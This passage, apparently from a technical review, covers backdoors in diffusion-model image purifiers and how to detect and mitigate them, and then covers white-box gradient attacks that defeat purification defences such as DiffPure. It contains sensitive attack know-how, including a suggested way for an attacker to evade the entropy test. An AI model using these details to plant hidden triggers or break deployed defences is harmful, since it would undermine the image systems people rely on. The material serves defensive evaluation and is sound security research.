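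Li and colleagues also state a significance level of 0.5. Read literally, this would allow a certificate to be wrong up to half the time, whereas Cohen and colleagues set the limit at 0.1%. With 10,000 noisy copies, the choice changes most radii only slightly, so it cannot explain a fall of 51 points. The drop at radius 0.5 is large enough to take seriously, but confirming the exact certified accuracies would require repeating the experiment with the noise level, units and significance level stated for every figure.

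## Checking a diffusion model for hidden triggers before using it

A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot try it, and the accuracy of a model backdoored with DIFF2 looks normal. Checks on where the model came from should come first, because no published test of finished weights is reliable enough to replace them.

### Where the weights came from

The buyer needs to know who trained the weights and who has changed them since. Later changes matter because adding a backdoor takes far less computing than training a diffusion model. To add one, Li and colleagues retrained ready-made models for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, or about 3,900 updates at their batch size. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoors in image generators, reports an attack that altered the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 in 17 seconds without any training data. An attacker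 can alter a copy of a respected model and upload it under a similar name.

A cryptographic hash reveals whether someone has swapped the original developer's model file for an altered one. It is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, and changing a single weight changes it. The buyer computes the hash of the download and compares it with the one the developer published. The published hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of the developer's private key signed the file. Neither shows that the developer was honest or that the training data was clean.

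After the purchase, the owner can record the hash of the file that passed the tests and check the file against it whenever the system starts. Converting the weights to a lower-precision format changes the hash and may change the model's behaviour, so the tests should run on the converted file.

Fine-tuning data needs the same scrutiny. The owner should know where each image came from, who could add to the collection and whether anything changed between review and training. Looking through a sample of the images is weak protection. If 0.3% of the collection contains the trigger, a reviewer who draws 500 images at random has about a 22% chance of seeing no poisoned ones, and the DIFF2 trigger is faint enough to overlook even when it appears in the sample. Keeping a copy of the model from before fine-tuning helps because later tests can compare the fine-tuned model with a trusted original.

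Training a model from scratch removes the outside supplier but not the risk of poisoned data. It makes sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the organisation controls its own images. Training a smaller model on trusted data, to use only as a reference, takes less computing power, but some of the differences in behaviour between the two models will then come from their difference in size.

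### Malicious code and malicious weights

Many weight files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as the file loads, so an attacker can use a model file to attack the computer that opens it. Some of the malicious Hugging Face models mentioned earlier worked this way. Scanners look for suspicious commands in such files. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and their descriptions, though a download may still come with separate scripts that need checking.

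A DIFF2 backdoor is stored in the denoiser's weights, and the attacker doesn't need to add a layer or change the file's size. Code scanners can't detect it because it contains no executable code, and converting the file to safetensors preserves it exactly. A clean scan from a model hub is therefore evidence only about code, unless the hub also describes a test of the model's behaviour.

### Why an acceptance test misses the backdoor

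In an ordinary acceptance test, the buyer compares the guarded classifier's accuracy with the advertised figures. The main DIFF2 model lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of that difference is about 0.44 points, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 86.3% to 84.5%. The standard error is now

√(0.863 × 0.137 / 10,000 + 0.845 × 0.155 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0050

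or half a percentage point, which makes the fall of 1.8 points about 3.6 standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The calculation treats the two results as independent, and running both models on the same images would usually make the comparison more sensitive.

A buyer can detect the drop in robust accuracy that a backdoor causes only by comparing the model with a trusted one that uses the same settings. In the same experiments, changing how the benign model removed noise lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 86.1% to 78.3%, a much larger drop than the backdoor caused.

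Even with matching settings, the gap might reflect ordinary variation in training. Li and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between copies trained without a backdoor, so their results can't establish whether 1.8 points is unusual. The direction of the change also varies. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under PGD was slightly higher with the backdoor, at 51.7% against 51.2% without it.

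The acceptance test is still worth running because it catches cruder attacks, such as the harmless corner patch, which greatly reduces clean accuracy.

### The entropy test

Li and colleagues also propose a test that requires no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the model's tendency to recreate what it saw in training. DIFF2 training pairs every ordinary image with a copy that contains the trigger, so a backdoored model that generates pictures from noise should sometimes generate the trigger as well. The test has four steps:

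1. Take a batch of clean images. Li and colleagues used 100.
2. Add noise up to a very late step, such as 1,000, instead of the 75 or so that a purifier would use.
3. Run the full denoising process back to zero.
4. Classify the results and measure how evenly the predicted labels spread across the classes.

The heavy noise is essential. By the earlier estimate, the trigger stands out by about eight standard deviations at step 75 but only about 0.014 at step 1,000. Clean and trigger images are then practically identical, and the denoiser has to generate most of the picture itself.

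The measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pictures that the classifier assigns to class k. With ten classes and a perfectly even spread, H is ln 10, or about 2.30. If every picture gets the same label, H is 0. A benign model should produce a varied mixture of horses, ships, frogs and so on. If many of the pictures contain a trigger that pushes the classifier towards one class, that class takes a larger share and the entropy falls.

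Li and colleagues tried this on 10 benign and 10 backdoored models and measured each one five times. Models with a targeted backdoor were easy to recognise. Those with an untargeted backdoor overlapped with the benign ones, presumably because the trigger does not push every picture towards the same label. Li and colleagues then removed extreme values and smoothed the remaining measurements with a moving average. After this filtering, a threshold of about 2.2 detected every backdoored model with no false alarms.

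The 2.2 threshold leaves little room for error. Entropy falls to 2.2 when one class takes about 26% of the pictures and the others share the rest equally. Random sampling also lowers the measured entropy. Over 100 pictures, a model that generates every class equally often would average about 2.26 and would fall below 2.2 in roughly one or two trials in a hundred. A model with no hidden trigger that generates slightly more cats than trucks would fall below 2.2 more often. Using more pictures per trial would reduce this problem.

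The threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other tasks. With the eight CelebA classes, the highest possible entropy is ln 8, or 2.08, so this threshold would flag every model. With 1,000 classes and 100 pictures, the maximum is 4.61, and a badly compromised model could score well above 2.2. Each user has to set the threshold using benign models that match their task.

The trial was also small, with only ten models per group. Zero false alarms in ten benign models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%, because a test with that rate would still pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same limit applies to missed backdoors. Measuring each model five times does not help because the repeats are not new models. The test would have to pass 59 benign models without an error to show, with the same confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below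 5%. Li and colleagues also seem to have chosen the threshold and filters using the same 20 models, which tends to make results look better than they would on new ones.

The result also depends on the classifier, because a trigger that hardly affects the classifier won't change the spread of its labels. The default DIFF2 trigger had much less effect on ViT than on ResNet-50, so a normal result with ViT would be weak evidence that a ResNet is safe. Running several types of classifier on the same pictures adds little computing time, because generating the pictures takes most of it. Five trials of 100 pictures at 1,000 steps per picture require 500,000 runs of the denoiser, compared with 750,000 for measuring clean accuracy on 10,000 images at 75 steps.

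The entropy test can miss triggers that don't fool the classifier by themselves. Li and colleagues expect a clear drop in entropy only when the trigger itself fools the classifier, which the corner patch was not designed to do. A better-made patch attack could also pass the acceptance test.

An attacker who knows about the entropy test may also be able to avoid it with the default kind of trigger. Li and colleagues included trigger images in training only up to step 300, where the trigger stands out from the noise by an estimated 1.8 standard deviations. A picture generated from scratch can still drift towards the trigger at that step. At step 125, the trigger stands out by about 5 standard deviations. If the attacker used trigger images only up to step 125, generated pictures would probably reach that step without the trigger and stay free of it. The backdoor could still work in a purifier,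 because purification in these experiments never adds noise beyond step 125. This is a prediction from the estimated trigger size, and Li and colleagues report no test against an attacker who tries to evade detection.

### Detectors built for image generators

Most research on finding backdoors in diffusion models concerns generators. In attacks such as BadDiffusion, a trigger in the starting noise makes the model produce one fixed picture. Several detectors try to recover the trigger from this behaviour, a process called trigger inversion.

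Elijah, which An, Chou and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a pattern that shifts the denoiser's output at the first step as a trigger would. It then adds the pattern to different samples of random noise and compares the generated images. If they are nearly identical, the model is probably backdoored.

Li and colleagues argue that Elijah would not work on DIFF2. The DIFF2 trigger is in the input image rather than the starting noise, so the expected shift may not occur. The outputs also stay varied, because a purifier with a DIFF2 backdoor returns a different photograph for each input. The arguments are reasonable, but Li and colleagues did not run Elijah to confirm them.

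TERD, a 2024 method by Mo and colleagues, compares the denoiser's results for two noise samples that share a candidate trigger, and adjusts the candidate until it accounts for what the results have in common. It then examines the recovered pattern, which tends to be close to zero for a benign model.

PureDiffusion, from *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, combines both kinds of evidence and looks for the shift across many denoising steps. It flags a model if the recovered trigger makes the outputs at least five times more alike than ordinary noise does, or if the trigger looks too unlike random noise. The experiments covered 100 benign models from Hugging Face and 200 backdoored ones, with both the attacks' usual triggers and more complex patterns. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected, with the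 usual triggers first and the difficult ones second:

| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89.1% / 25.0% | 96.2% / 11.7% | 100% / 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | 43.2% / 15.9% | 92.5% / 65.5% | 100% / 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 11.5% / 8.2% | 88.9% / 5.8% | 100% / 76.2% |

PureDiffusion wrongly flagged at most about 4% of benign models, while Elijah flagged between 13% and 53%, depending on the experiment. The large drops in detection rate for Elijah and TERD show that detection depends heavily on the trigger, and a buyer does not know which trigger an attacker chose.

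A further experiment suggests how well PureDiffusion might work on a purifier. When an attacker trained generators to produce several target pictures, comparing the outputs detected only 52.5% of the backdoored models, while examining the recovered trigger detected 97.9%. DIFF2 has as many possible outputs as there are input photographs, so comparing outputs would probably work even less well. Examining the trigger might not help either, because PureDiffusion looks for it in the starting noise. The PureDiffusion paper mentions purification as an application at risk, but its detection experiments use generators.

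A recovered trigger needs careful handling, because in nearly half of the PureDiffusion experiments, the recovered pattern activated the backdoor more reliably than the attacker's original.

Other detectors inspect individual inputs while the model is running. UFID (Guan and colleagues, 2024) slightly changes an input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously similar. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors the denoiser's noise predictions, which normally change little from one step to the next but can jump suddenly when a trigger is present. The detector learns the normal range at each step from 500 clean prompts and flags any prompt that exceeds it. It needs access to the noise predictions but not the weights.

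In tests on five attacks against text-to-image models, this method classified 86.1% of prompts correctly on average, compared with 64.5% for UFID. UFID did well against an attack that produced very similar pictures each time (91.9%) but was close to 50% against one that altered only part of the picture. The published comparison covers only text-to-image models, but purification also produces a noise prediction at every step, so an owner could collect the same records. However, DIFF2 trains the denoiser to predict the noise in trigger images as accurately as in ordinary ones, so there is little reason to expect a jump. A harmless trigger might be easier to detect this way, because the denoiser has to change the image.

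Lin and colleagues' BackdoorDM benchmark also includes no attack that makes a purifier preserve a small hostile change. It compares nine attacks and includes four defences, among them Elijah and TERD. The attacks aim to produce a fixed picture, insert a patch, add or replace an object, or change the style. A good score would therefore not show that a detector can find DIFF2.

Detectors that score well on familiar attacks can also miss a backdoor that works differently. In *BadRSSD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues put a backdoor into a new kind of diffusion model, one that learns compact descriptions of images, and hid the link between trigger and target inside those descriptions. Elijah detected 5% to 18% of these backdoors, depending on how much of the training data was poisoned, compared with 82% to 100% of BadDiffusion backdoors. TERD detected 4% to 7%. These figures come from the team that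 designed the attack, and the model they attacked was not a purifier.

Of these detectors, only the entropy test has reported results on backdoored purifiers. A natural next step would be to adapt trigger inversion to search for one pattern that survives purification and changes the classifier's prediction on many photographs. None of these papers reports trying that.

### Limiting the damage from a doubtful model

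An owner who cannot rule out a backdoor might try to make it harmless. Li and colleagues tested three ways of doing so.

After purification, re-projection moves any pixel value that has changed by more than a set limit back to that limit. This would restrain a purifier that adds large changes, but the default DIFF2 trigger is already in the input, so keeping the output close to the input helps preserve it. With a limit of 8/255, trigger success was 85.6%, slightly above the 81.7% without re-projection. Accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples fell to 33.4% because the limit preserved those changes too. A looser limit of 16/255 restored that accuracy to 83.9% but left trigger success at 87.4%. Re-projection probably would not stop a harmless trigger either. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the denoiser's own change can be as small as 8/255, which is within both limits.

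Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, worked much better at first. Li and colleagues put adversarially trained classifiers behind the backdoored purifier and attacked them with the ordinary DIFF2 trigger. They then let the attacker adapt by designing a stronger trigger on an adversarially trained surrogate.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success, ordinary trigger | Untargeted success, adapted trigger |
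|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 26.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 22.2% | 49.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.2% | 22.7% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 73.5% | 28.4% | 55.2% |

The ordinary trigger had almost no effect. ResNet-50 already misclassified 19.8% of clean images, so the trigger added only 2.4 points. The adapted trigger brought the attack's success rate back to 49.5%, but it can be more visible. Its mixing weight can be as high as 0.2, which allows changes of up to 51 brightness levels per pixel value, four times the default. The experiment changed the surrogate and the strength together, so it does not show how much success an attacker could regain with a faint trigger.

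With adversarial training, clean accuracy with ResNet-50 was about nine points lower than with the ordinary classifier. The owner also has to retrain the classifier, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to use a purifier. For an owner who can accept both drawbacks, adversarial training is the most useful of the three measures because it forces the attacker to use a more visible trigger. Li and colleagues did not test it against harmless triggers.

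Pruning is meant to remove the backdoor itself. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), Wu and Wang found that slightly disturbing the neurons of a backdoored network can cause the backdoor behaviour even without the trigger. Their method removes the most sensitive neurons, and it worked well in their tests with only a little clean data.

Diffusion models have been harder to check. Chou and colleagues adapted the method to see whether it would reveal BadDiffusion's hidden target picture, but the results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made the error increase sharply.

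Li and colleagues applied the method, using the full clean dataset, to a DIFF2 model with a targeted trigger. At a learning rate of 0.00005, clean accuracy had dropped below 25% by the time attack success fell below 20%. At 0.0002, attack success was close to zero, but clean accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to DIFF2's training, which ties the backdoor so closely to normal denoising that removing the backdoor damages denoising too.

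Newer repair methods do less damage, at least in generators. *Backdoor Sentinel* retrains the model only at the denoising steps where the detector found a jump. Across four text-to-image attacks, this cut average attack success from 84.9% to 1.5% with little effect on picture quality. The repair needs a prompt that sets off the backdoor and a second model that responds normally to that prompt. A company running a generator may want to repair it to keep a style or skill that other models lack. A purifier seldom has anything like that to keep, so an owner with a trustworthy second model can install that one instead.

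## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Even if a purifier has not been tampered with, an attacker who has the weights of both the purifier and the classifier, and knows their settings, can run the whole system on their own computer and adjust an image until it still fools the classifier after purification. Researchers call this a white-box attack. It is fair to assume that an attacker can get the weights of a purifier from a public download site. This is less certain for a private classifier, although attacks prepared on one system sometimes work on another.

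Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, up to the purifier's timestep t\*.
2. Run every denoising step and then the classifier.
3. Work backwards through the classifier, the denoising steps and the noising to find how each pixel of the input affects the error.
4. Shift the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error, without exceeding the perturbation budget.

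Once the random numbers are fixed, the chain has an ordinary gradient. But computing it takes a lot of memory, the noise changes on every run, and a programmer can easily compute the wrong gradient without noticing. These problems weaken the attack and inflate the defence's score.

### Fitting the gradient into memory

Software normally computes a gradient by storing all of the network's intermediate values and reusing them in the backward pass. DiffPure runs its denoiser about 100 times on each CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker using this method would have to store about 100 sets of values.

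Checkpointing saves memory by storing only the image at each step. To compute the gradient, the software works backwards through the steps. At each one, it loads the saved image, runs that denoising step again, computes its gradient and discards the intermediate results. A hundred saved CIFAR-10 images take up little more than a megabyte. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured the trade-off on a purifier that uses a different kind of generative model. Checkpointing roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant, while the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps.

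Lee and Kim introduced a faster alternative, the surrogate process, in 2023. The attacker computes the gradient through a shortened version of the purifier, for example with 10 long denoising steps instead of 100 short ones, and then tests the image on the full version. The two versions produce similar images, so a change that defeats one often defeats the other. In tests by Du and colleagues, the surrogate took about 4 minutes per image and left DiffPure with 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 18 minutes and about 42% for the full gradient.

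In 2022, Nie and colleagues attacked the defence using the adjoint method, which saves memory but gives only an approximate gradient. When Du and colleagues repeated this attack on 100 images and purified each result 50 times, accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.7%. The attack also took 23 minutes per image, longer than with an exact gradient.

The length of the purification also affects how hard the defence is to attack. Like Nie and colleagues, *DiffAttack* reports the best robust accuracy at a moderate length, but it attributes the weakness of short purifications to their gradients being easier to compute. Some of the apparent benefit of a longer purification may therefore come from the difficulty of computing the gradient, so a tester who raises t\* should check that the gradient is still accurate.

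### Averaging over random draws

A gradient from one draw shows how to defeat one particular pattern of noise, but the deployed system will use another. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(Pₙ(x)), y)

Here Pₙ(x) is the image from draw n, f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the error. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The random error in g is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so using 64 draws instead of 10 makes it about 2.5 times smaller.

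*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) computed the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each number of draws, N, and compared the results. The gradients disagreed less as N increased, up to about 64. Earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20 draws.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging gradients over an image's purifications produces a poor compromise, because some purifications are vulnerable and others are not. Its attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues dispute the need for this. They reran DiffHammer and the standard attack with corrected gradients and a majority vote over 10 draws. On DiffPure, DiffHammer left 38.3% robust accuracy and the standard attack left 39.5%, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP, a purifier that pulls each denoising step towards the input image, DiffHammer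 was clearly weaker, leaving 25.4% robust accuracy against the standard attack's 16.8%.

### Replacing the purifier with the identity

Some defences have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect on the result, while a slightly larger one makes the result jump. Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against such defences. BPDA runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with something simpler, usually the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

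This works for JPEG because the compressed picture is almost the same as the original, so a pixel change that would raise the classifier's error after compression also tends to raise it when made before compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how several purifiers change clean images. Simple filters and JPEG barely changed them, but diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes. With a diffusion purifier, BPDA therefore uses the classifier's gradient for a picture that differs from the attacker's input, and ignores everything the denoiser did to produce that picture.

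On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Du and colleagues found that DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 86.1% under BPDA to 41.8% under the full gradient, with 20 draws per gradient in both attacks. In both cases, they purified the finished attack images 50 times to obtain the answer.

GDMP shows how far one defence's score can depend on the gradient method. Kassis and colleagues collected these results, all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the answer taken from one draw:

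| How the attacker treats GDMP | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores the purifier | 90.1% |
| BPDA | 75.6% |
| Surrogate process | 24.5% |
| Full gradient, including the pull towards the input | 19.5% |

A buyer who sees a high score for a diffusion purifier under BPDA should ask for a full-gradient test.

### Errors in the attack code

Even attacks that claimed to use exact gradients often did not. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier checkpointing code and found several faults.

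One problem was a rounding error. The denoiser takes the timestep as an input, and the code could use a slightly different timestep when it ran the denoiser a second time. These differences built up over the chain. On a CIFAR-10 test image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself after the usual 100 steps.

Earlier attacks had another fault when used against purifiers such as GDMP, which use the input image to guide the denoising. The guidance lets the input influence the result at every step, not only at the start, but the attacks left this influence out. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not keep by default. On one test image, leaving it out caused an error more than a hundred times the size of the true gradient.

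In its surrogate process, DiffHammer's code ran the purifier with short steps but then applied gradients meant for longer steps to the saved images. The resulting error was again about as large as the true gradient. Kassis and colleagues also used the same random numbers and graphics-card routines in both passes so that the passes matched exactly, but this made little difference for DiffPure.

To measure the combined effect, they repeated a 2024 test by Liu and colleagues. The test purified each finished attack image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any answer was wrong. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 30.9%, from 56.3% in the original test.

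The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was about 92%, but the original attacks had barely tested it. With the missing gradients included and a majority vote over 128 draws, its robust accuracy was 25.8% with one classifier and 27.7% with another.

Testers can catch most of these faults before starting a long experiment. When the code repeats a denoising step during the backward pass, the result should exactly match the image saved during the forward pass. On a chain short enough to fit in memory, the checkpointed gradient should also agree with the ordinary one. Du and colleagues checked that their two gradients agreed to within about one part in a million.

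### How the estimates fell

The table shows how estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have changed, all at an attack budget of 8/255. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are a smaller and a larger version of WideResNet, a common image classifier. The results from 2022 to 2024 are historical and should not guide a purchase today.

| Source | Classifier | Draws per gradient | Rule for the answer | Robust accuracy |
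|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 (history) | WRN-28-10 | 10–20 | One draw | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 (history) | WRN-28-10 | 10–20 | One draw | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 (history) | WRN-28-10 | 10–20 | One draw | 46.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 (history) | WRN-70-16 | 10 | Fails if any of 10 draws is wrong | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-28-10 | 128 | One draw | 48.1% |
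| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-70-16 | 10 | Fails if any of 10 draws is wrong | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-70-16 | 10 | Majority of 10 | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-70-16 | 128 | Majority of 128 | 47.7% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WRN-28-10 | 20 | Average of 50 | 41.8–42.8% |

Some of the historical figures are second-hand. The figures for DiffAttack and DiffHammer, and the usual range of 10 to 20 draws, come from Kassis and colleagues. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) quote Lee and Kim's figure as 46.84%, with a margin of 1.44 points. Kassis and colleagues give it as 48.28%, which equals that figure plus the margin.

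When measured with a single purification per image, the defence's estimated accuracy under attack fell by more than 20 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. Much of the later drop to 17.2% comes from a stricter rule that takes more than one purification into account. Wang and colleagues proposed it because an attacker can resubmit the same image until the random noise happens to favour them, so testing a single purification understates the risk. Better gradients also contributed. Under the stricter rule, accuracy against the standard attack was 36.9% with the DiffHammer code and 17.2% with the corrected code.

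The any-of-10 figures do not show how many of the failures the attacker caused. The test purifies the image 10 times after every round of the attack, for up to 100 rounds, and counts a single wrong answer as a failure. An unaltered photograph would also produce some wrong answers if it were purified that many times. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy (89.1%) from one purification per image, so there is no matching baseline. A fair control would purify each unaltered photograph as many times as the attacked ones and count failures the same way.

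Du and colleagues also object that an attack that stops at the first wrong answer may have found only an unlucky draw of the random noise used in purification. They therefore save the final attack images and purify each one 50 more times with fresh noise. With the DiffAttack method, this gave a robust accuracy of 61.6%, well above the published 46.9%. Single draws also gave less stable results. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one draw and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50.

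For a system that combines many draws into one answer, the best current estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 range from about 39% to 48%. The two research teams used different classifiers and rules. They tested 256 and 510 images, so sampling error alone is two to three points. Given those differences, the results agree fairly well.

Accuracy under attack declines similarly on ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.4% with a WideResNet-50-2. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, respectively, using 20 draws per gradient and 50 for the final prediction, but they tested only 100 images. Kassis and colleagues measured 29.7% with WideResNet-50-2, using 16 draws per gradient and a majority vote over 8.

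### What the attack does to the denoiser

The original case for purification was that its output should look like clean data, whatever the input. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work that makes this precise. If x is the input and x̂₀ a possible purified image, then

Pr(x̂₀ | x) ∝ p(x̂₀) · exp(−ᾱ ‖x̂₀ − x‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)))

The first factor, p(x̂₀), measures how common the image x̂₀ is among natural images. The second favours images close to the input. Adversarial images are very rare among natural images, so p(x̂₀) is tiny for them and the purifier should almost never produce one.

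The formula assumes a perfect denoiser. A real one is a neural network that only approximates the distribution of natural images, and its mistakes depend on its input. Kassis and colleagues argue that the standard attack exploits those mistakes. They write the attacker's goal, the probability of a wrong answer, as a sum over all the paths that the denoising could take:

Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong | x̂₀) · p(path | x) d(path)

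The classifier appears only in the first term, which gives each finished image a chance of being misclassified that does not depend on x. Changing x affects only how likely the denoiser is to follow each path. The attack therefore works by making the denoiser produce more of the images that the classifier gets wrong, which breaks the assumption that purified images follow the clean distribution.

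The attacker never changes the denoiser's stored weights. The paper describes the attacker as optimising the weights because its notation treats the network's behaviour on each input as if it were a separate set of weights.

The argument is right about where the weak point is, but the equation does not prove that an attack will succeed. It also holds for any other random process placed in front of a classifier, even a perfect denoiser. An attacker could still influence a perfect denoiser's output, because x appears in the first formula, but could only push it towards natural-looking images near the attacked photograph. The low accuracies in the experiments show that real denoisers are much easier to steer.

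The equation also does not show what the misclassified outputs look like. Some may contain an adversarial pattern that the denoiser preserved or created. Others may be convincing pictures of the wrong thing, such as a deer where the photograph showed a horse. A tester could separate the two cases by showing the purified images to people or to unrelated classifiers. A stronger classifier might fix the first kind of error but could not fix the second.

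The experiments do support one of the theory's predictions, that an attack needs no special additions once its gradient is correct. DiffAttack adds an objective at each denoising step to push the image off course. On ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier, it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving 42.2% robust accuracy under a majority vote compared with 32.8%.

### Changes that survive a majority vote

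A majority vote helps because many attack images fool the classifier on some draws but not on most. In experiments by Kassis and colleagues, GDMP's robust accuracy rose from 16.8% with 10 votes to 32.8% with 128, even though the attacker also used more draws.

They then designed an attack to defeat the vote. Ordinary attacks shift each pixel separately, producing a fine pattern that noise easily hides. The new attack makes smooth (low-frequency) changes that extend across neighbouring pixels. Averaging over an area tends to cancel the noise while preserving these changes. At step 100, the noise on a single pixel value has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels. Averaged over a 5 × 5 patch, that falls to about 8, so a shift of a few levels across the patch is much easier for the denoiser to detect and keep.

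The attack adapts UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks from images. It passes the photograph through a chain of filters that each replace every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker optimises a separate set of weights for each pixel, so that the filters change the image most where people are least likely to notice. The attacker also changes the pixels directly, and the filters then smooth out these changes. For CIFAR-10, the chain has four filters, covering areas from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels.

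This attack has no ℓ∞ limit. It uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, which compares the responses of a neural network to each. The attack minimises

L + c · max(LPIPS − 0.05, 0)

where L is now a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more likely to be wrong, and c is a large constant. The second term is zero while the visible difference stays below 0.05 and rises steeply above it. The attack also discards any result that exceeds the limit.

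DiffPure and GDMP kept almost no robust accuracy against an attacker who knew about them. Under a majority vote, DiffPure kept 2.7% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10 with 128 votes and 0% on ImageNet with 8. GDMP kept at most 0.4% on either dataset. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not help, and accuracy fell to 0.8%.

These figures are not directly comparable with results at 8/255, because the attacker may change some pixels by much more. Kassis and colleagues cite earlier studies to claim that changes below 0.05 are hard to see, and they tried no other measure of visibility. If people never look at the images, as with an automatic content filter, the attacker may not need to keep the change invisible.

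In a separate test, *TARO* (2026) applied the low-frequency attack to a version of DiffPure built on EDM, a newer type of diffusion model, and to a purifier that denoises in one step. Both scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10, with 20 draws per gradient. The paper also proposes its own purifier and reports that it holds up much better, but the purifier's designers ran that test themselves.

### Remaining weakness or added vulnerability

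If the purifier has not been tampered with, most of this weakness was already in the classifier, and the purifier failed to remove it. An undefended classifier usually fails almost completely when an attacker optimises directly against it with pixel changes of up to 8/255. With DiffPure and a majority vote, about 40% of images are still classified correctly under attack. The purifier does make attacks harder, but by much less than the 2022 results suggested.

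Some individual attack images may exploit a vulnerability that the purifier adds. An attacker who optimises through the purifier looks for changes that work after cleaning, and some of those changes might be harmless without it. Neither Kassis and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report how their finished attack images affect the bare classifier. Testing this would take little computation, since the images already exist and the classifier runs in a fraction of a second.

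This kind of added vulnerability would matter little to an attacker who knows the classifier, since they could have fooled it directly. It could matter more if the purifier is public and the classifier is secret. If the weak point is the denoiser, as the theory of Kassis and colleagues implies, an attacker might be able to develop much of the attack using only the purifier. Their experiments do not test this because they use gradients from the real classifier.

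A classifier on its own always gives the same photograph the same label, but the randomness in a purifier can change the label from one run to the next. An attacker who can resubmit an image can exploit this weakness without computing gradients.

A tester comparing a suspect purifier with a trusted one should use the same gradient method, number of draws and rule for deciding the answer for both.

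### The case for randomness

Defenders can reply that the purifier's randomness protects it, since the attacker can't know which noise the system will use. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the source of the 20-purification test, Liu and colleagues tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from randomness, which helps the models avoid effective attacks, and that the models are poor at removing an attacker's changes. They suggest also training the diffusion model on adversarial changes so that it learns to remove them.

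When Nie and colleagues made DiffPure's reverse process deterministic in 2022, its robust accuracy fell by about 30 points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response to an image and more often weaken the attacker's changes by smoothing them.

Randomness can raise a robustness score just by making gradients noisy, which an attacker can overcome by averaging more draws. It can also give protection that no amount of averaging removes. A tester can tell the two apart by continuing to increase the number of draws per gradient. Kassis and colleagues found that using more than 128 draws on CIFAR-10 brought the attacker negligible gains, so the accuracy that remains under a vote, nearly 48% for DiffPure, is probably more than an effect of noisy gradients. But that accuracy holds only against small changes to individual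 pixels, since the low-frequency attack removed almost all of it despite the same randomness.

The NADD purifier of Nguyen and colleagues takes the idea further by using much more noise. That much noise would normally destroy the picture, so NADD pulls the image back towards the input during the early denoising steps. It aims for a random point a short distance from the input, because returning to the input itself would restore the attacker's changes. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end. When Nguyen and colleagues let it continue to the end, robust accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

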